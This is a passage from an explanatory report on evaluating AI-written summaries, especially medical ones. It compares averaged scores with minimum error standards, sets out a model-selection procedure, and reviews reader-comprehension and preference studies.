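where the weights add up to 1. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) defines final accuracy as the average of completeness and faithfulness. *APPSI-139* (2026), a study of privacy-policy summaries, combines ratings for fidelity, completeness, clarity and conciseness into one score. It warns that simplifying legal language can distort people's obligations, but a combined score can hide such a distortion if the summary is short and clear.

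A minimum standard, by contrast, rejects any summary that falls below a set level on one property, however good the rest is. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three drafts of a discharge summary for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Draft 1 reads well but tells the patient to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, a mistake that can be fatal. Draft 2 gets the ward number and the time of arrival wrong. Draft 3 has no errors but is confusing and incomplete.

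| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's factuality rating (out of 5) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Share of claims supported | 19/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |

Draft 1 has the highest average. If the hospital requires a factuality rating of at least 4, Draft 1 doesn't qualify, and Draft 2 has the higher average of the other two.

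Giving factuality more weight could also work, but only within a narrow range. If coverage and clarity share the remaining weight equally, Draft 1 wins until factuality counts for about 43% of the total, and Draft 2 wins from there to 50%. Above that, Draft 3 wins, although few doctors would want to use it. A weight that works for these three drafts might also not work for others.

A minimum standard for the share of supported claims could let the wrong draft through, because that share doesn't measure harm. If the hospital required support for 92% of claims, it would accept Draft 1 and reject Draft 2. A list of unacceptable errors is a safer standard than a percentage.

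Minimum standards have drawbacks too. Sometimes no draft will pass, and a person will have to write the summary. A summary can also pass with errors that nobody detects, and even GauntletScore missed nearly a quarter of unsupported claims. For a news digest, where most errors do little damage, a weighted sum may be good enough.

### A procedure for choosing a model

The studies so far suggest the following order of work for a hospital, publisher or developer that has to choose a model.

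| Step | Cost | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the reader and the decision the summary is for | A few conversations with readers | A model that suits somebody else's needs |
| 2. List disqualifying errors before reading any output | A few hours of specialists' time | A good average that hides a dangerous mistake |
| 3. Have experts rate coverage and factuality with the source | Usually the most expensive step | Errors and omissions that ordinary readers can't notice |
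| 4. Have other experts choose between summaries, some with the source and some without | Two groups of judges | Ratings that merely repeat a general liking, and choices that depend on unnoticed errors |
| 5. Test the metric on pairs of similar quality | Mostly analysis, if steps 3 and 4 include such pairs | A metric that can only identify bad models |
| 6. Check whether length explains the result | A simple calculation, or a second round of choices at equal length | A model that wins by writing more or less |
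| 7. Report disagreements between scores and choices | Space, and sometimes an awkward result | A single number that conceals a serious trade-off |

Cachola and colleagues had the people who asked the questions judge the summaries. A hospital can't have every reader judge its summaries, but it can recruit the family doctors who receive them.

The list of disqualifying errors should include omissions, which made up nearly all the serious errors in the San Francisco discharge summaries. The hospital should write the list before anyone sees the drafts, or people may excuse an error in a summary they like.

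Checking summaries against the source takes time. If a doctor needs ten minutes per summary, two doctors checking 100 summaries each will need about 33 hours in total. Because the PLABA organizers expected this work to be slow, they checked accuracy in only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts. Such sampling is sensible for comparing systems, but it could easily miss a rare, dangerous error.

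Preferences take less work to collect than scores. With four summaries, comparing every pair takes six choices, but a knockout tournament like the one Cachola and colleagues used takes three. The tournament identifies a favorite but gives little information about which summaries rank third and fourth.

Splitting the doctors into two groups, one that sees only the drafts and one that also has the patient's notes, shows how much access to the source affects their preferences. If the first group chooses Draft 1 and the second rejects it, the hospital has found an error that its staff would miss in normal use. If both groups choose Draft 1, the second group may not have checked the notes, so the hospital should point out the error and ask again.

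Researchers often report a combined score and leave out the cases where its parts disagree. Those cases are often the most useful to a buyer, who may weigh the parts differently. A report could give the win rate for each type of reader, the number of disqualifying errors, and a few examples in which the preferred summary scored lower.

### Testing what readers can do

A task-based test measures what people can do with a summary, whereas ratings and choices depend on what they think of it. Readers see one version of a text, then answer questions or make a decision using only that version. For the knee trial, the question might be whether the benefit of exercise classes lasts for a year. A doctor who had read Summary A could answer it, but one who had read Summary B could only guess, even if they liked the summary.

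*Is Summary Useful or Not?* reports an experiment in which graduate students read news articles, human summaries, or summaries from eight systems. No student saw two versions of the same article, and each saw the same number of texts from every system. When students answered questions based on the full articles, summaries cut their time by 61%, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 51% to 24%. When they assigned topics, summaries cut their time by 59% with no loss of accuracy.

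The best summary depended on the task. GPT-3's general summaries came second for assigning topics but second to last for answering questions. ROUGE-1 scores correlated strongly with performance on question answering (0.89 to 0.98 across the eight systems). They correlated only moderately with performance on assigning topics and on judging how similar two articles were, and those correlations could have been due to chance.

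The students didn't say which summaries they preferred, but the crowd workers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* preferred GPT-3's summaries of similar news articles to those by BART, BRIO and T0. Students who read GPT-3's summaries got 20% of the answers exactly right, compared with 31% for BRIO, 26% for T0 and 23% for BART. The readers and articles were different in the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

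In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 complete responses from 150 people without medical training. Readers rated human and generated summaries similarly, but multiple-choice questions showed that they understood the human ones better. Readability formulas gave better scores to the generated summaries, even though readers understood them less well.

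In a smaller set of 459 responses that passed stricter quality checks, people who rated a summary higher also understood it slightly better. Faithfulness ratings were most strongly linked to understanding, but a rating one standard deviation higher went with a normalized test score only 0.048 higher. Of ten automatic metrics, only QAEval, which is based on question answering, significantly predicted understanding.

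*ReLay* found a different pattern. Fifty people without medical training read three expert-written summaries, then asked a chatbot about three other reviews and read summaries it adapted to their questions. With the adapted summaries, they scored higher on comprehension (9.83 against 9.03) and gave higher ratings on all nine scales. But individual readers' ratings had almost no correlation with their comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction), although a study of 50 people could have missed a modest correlation.

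On average, readers liked and understood the adapted summaries better. But they may have learned something from the chatbot conversation before they read the summary, and everyone read the adapted versions last.

Preference has also matched a task result in medicine. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) made three kinds of summary from hospital admission notes and trained language models to identify heart failure from the summaries. They measured success by the probability that a model would give a higher risk to a random patient with heart failure than to one without.

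| Version | Average words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.939 |
| Written in one step | 262 | 0.927 |
| Four separate sections | 195 | 0.921 |
| Sections condensed again | 87 | 0.900 |

The two clinicians in the study judged the one-step version more relevant than the shortest one in 9 of 12 comparisons, and more useful for decisions in the same number. A language-model judge rated the shortest version the most factual, so the clinicians' choices agreed with the task result but the factuality score did not. However, 9 of 12 could be due to chance, and programs rather than doctors made the diagnoses. Much of the shortest version's deficit also came from one model, Phi-4, which scored 0.873.

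Tests with doctors are rarer. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared metrics of summary quality with the treatment decisions clinicians made from the summaries, and found mostly weak correlations. It attributes this to the metrics measuring similar wording instead of whether important clinical facts are present.

A decision test should also include some bad summaries, because a test with only correct ones can't show whether people rely on errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions with a language model's help. They weren't told that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model improved their accuracy but also led them to rely on false answers.

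Task-based tests still require someone to choose the questions, just as coverage scores require someone to choose the nuggets. When three medical annotators for *ReLay* picked questions for the same ten abstracts, their selections overlapped by only 41%. These tests can be inexpensive. *ReLay*'s 50 readers spent an average of 88 minutes each and earned $8 an hour, for a total of about $590. A similar test with doctors would cost far more.

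### Preference as the final measure

The main reason to let readers decide is that their judgments reflect what they need better than a metric does. They can value an explanation, a useful order or a cautious tone even if no one listed it as a criterion. A complete and accurate summary also doesn't help a hospital if its doctors won't read it.

Training on preferences can improve the content of summaries as well as their style. In the Reddit study, where judges could read the original posts, the models trained on the judges' choices scored higher than the supervised baselines for coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest improvement in coverage.

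The case against relying on preferences is that readers can't object to errors they don't notice. *ReLay*'s readers rated the adapted summaries as more faithful than the expert-written ones. In a separate test of GPT-5.2, adapting summaries to a reader's life story lowered the share of supported claims from 97.6% to 92.3%. For explanations the model added, support in the medical literature fell from 64% to 49%. GPT-5.2 checked its own output, and the readers had rated different summaries, but they probably wouldn't have noticed such a decline.

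Simplicity may create the same problem. *FactPICO* (2024) compared plain-language summaries of medical trials by three older models and found a trade-off between simplicity and factuality. GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote simpler summaries than Alpaca but added more unsupported information.

The person who chooses a summary also may not be the person harmed by its mistakes. For example, a doctor may prefer the clear draft with the wrong methotrexate schedule, which the patient would then follow. Preference is a reasonable final measure when readers can check the summary themselves or when mistakes do little harm. In medicine and law, using preference only to choose among summaries that experts have already checked makes more sense.

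Experts can also edit the summaries that readers prefer, as they did in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* to preserve the scientific meaning of simplified summaries.
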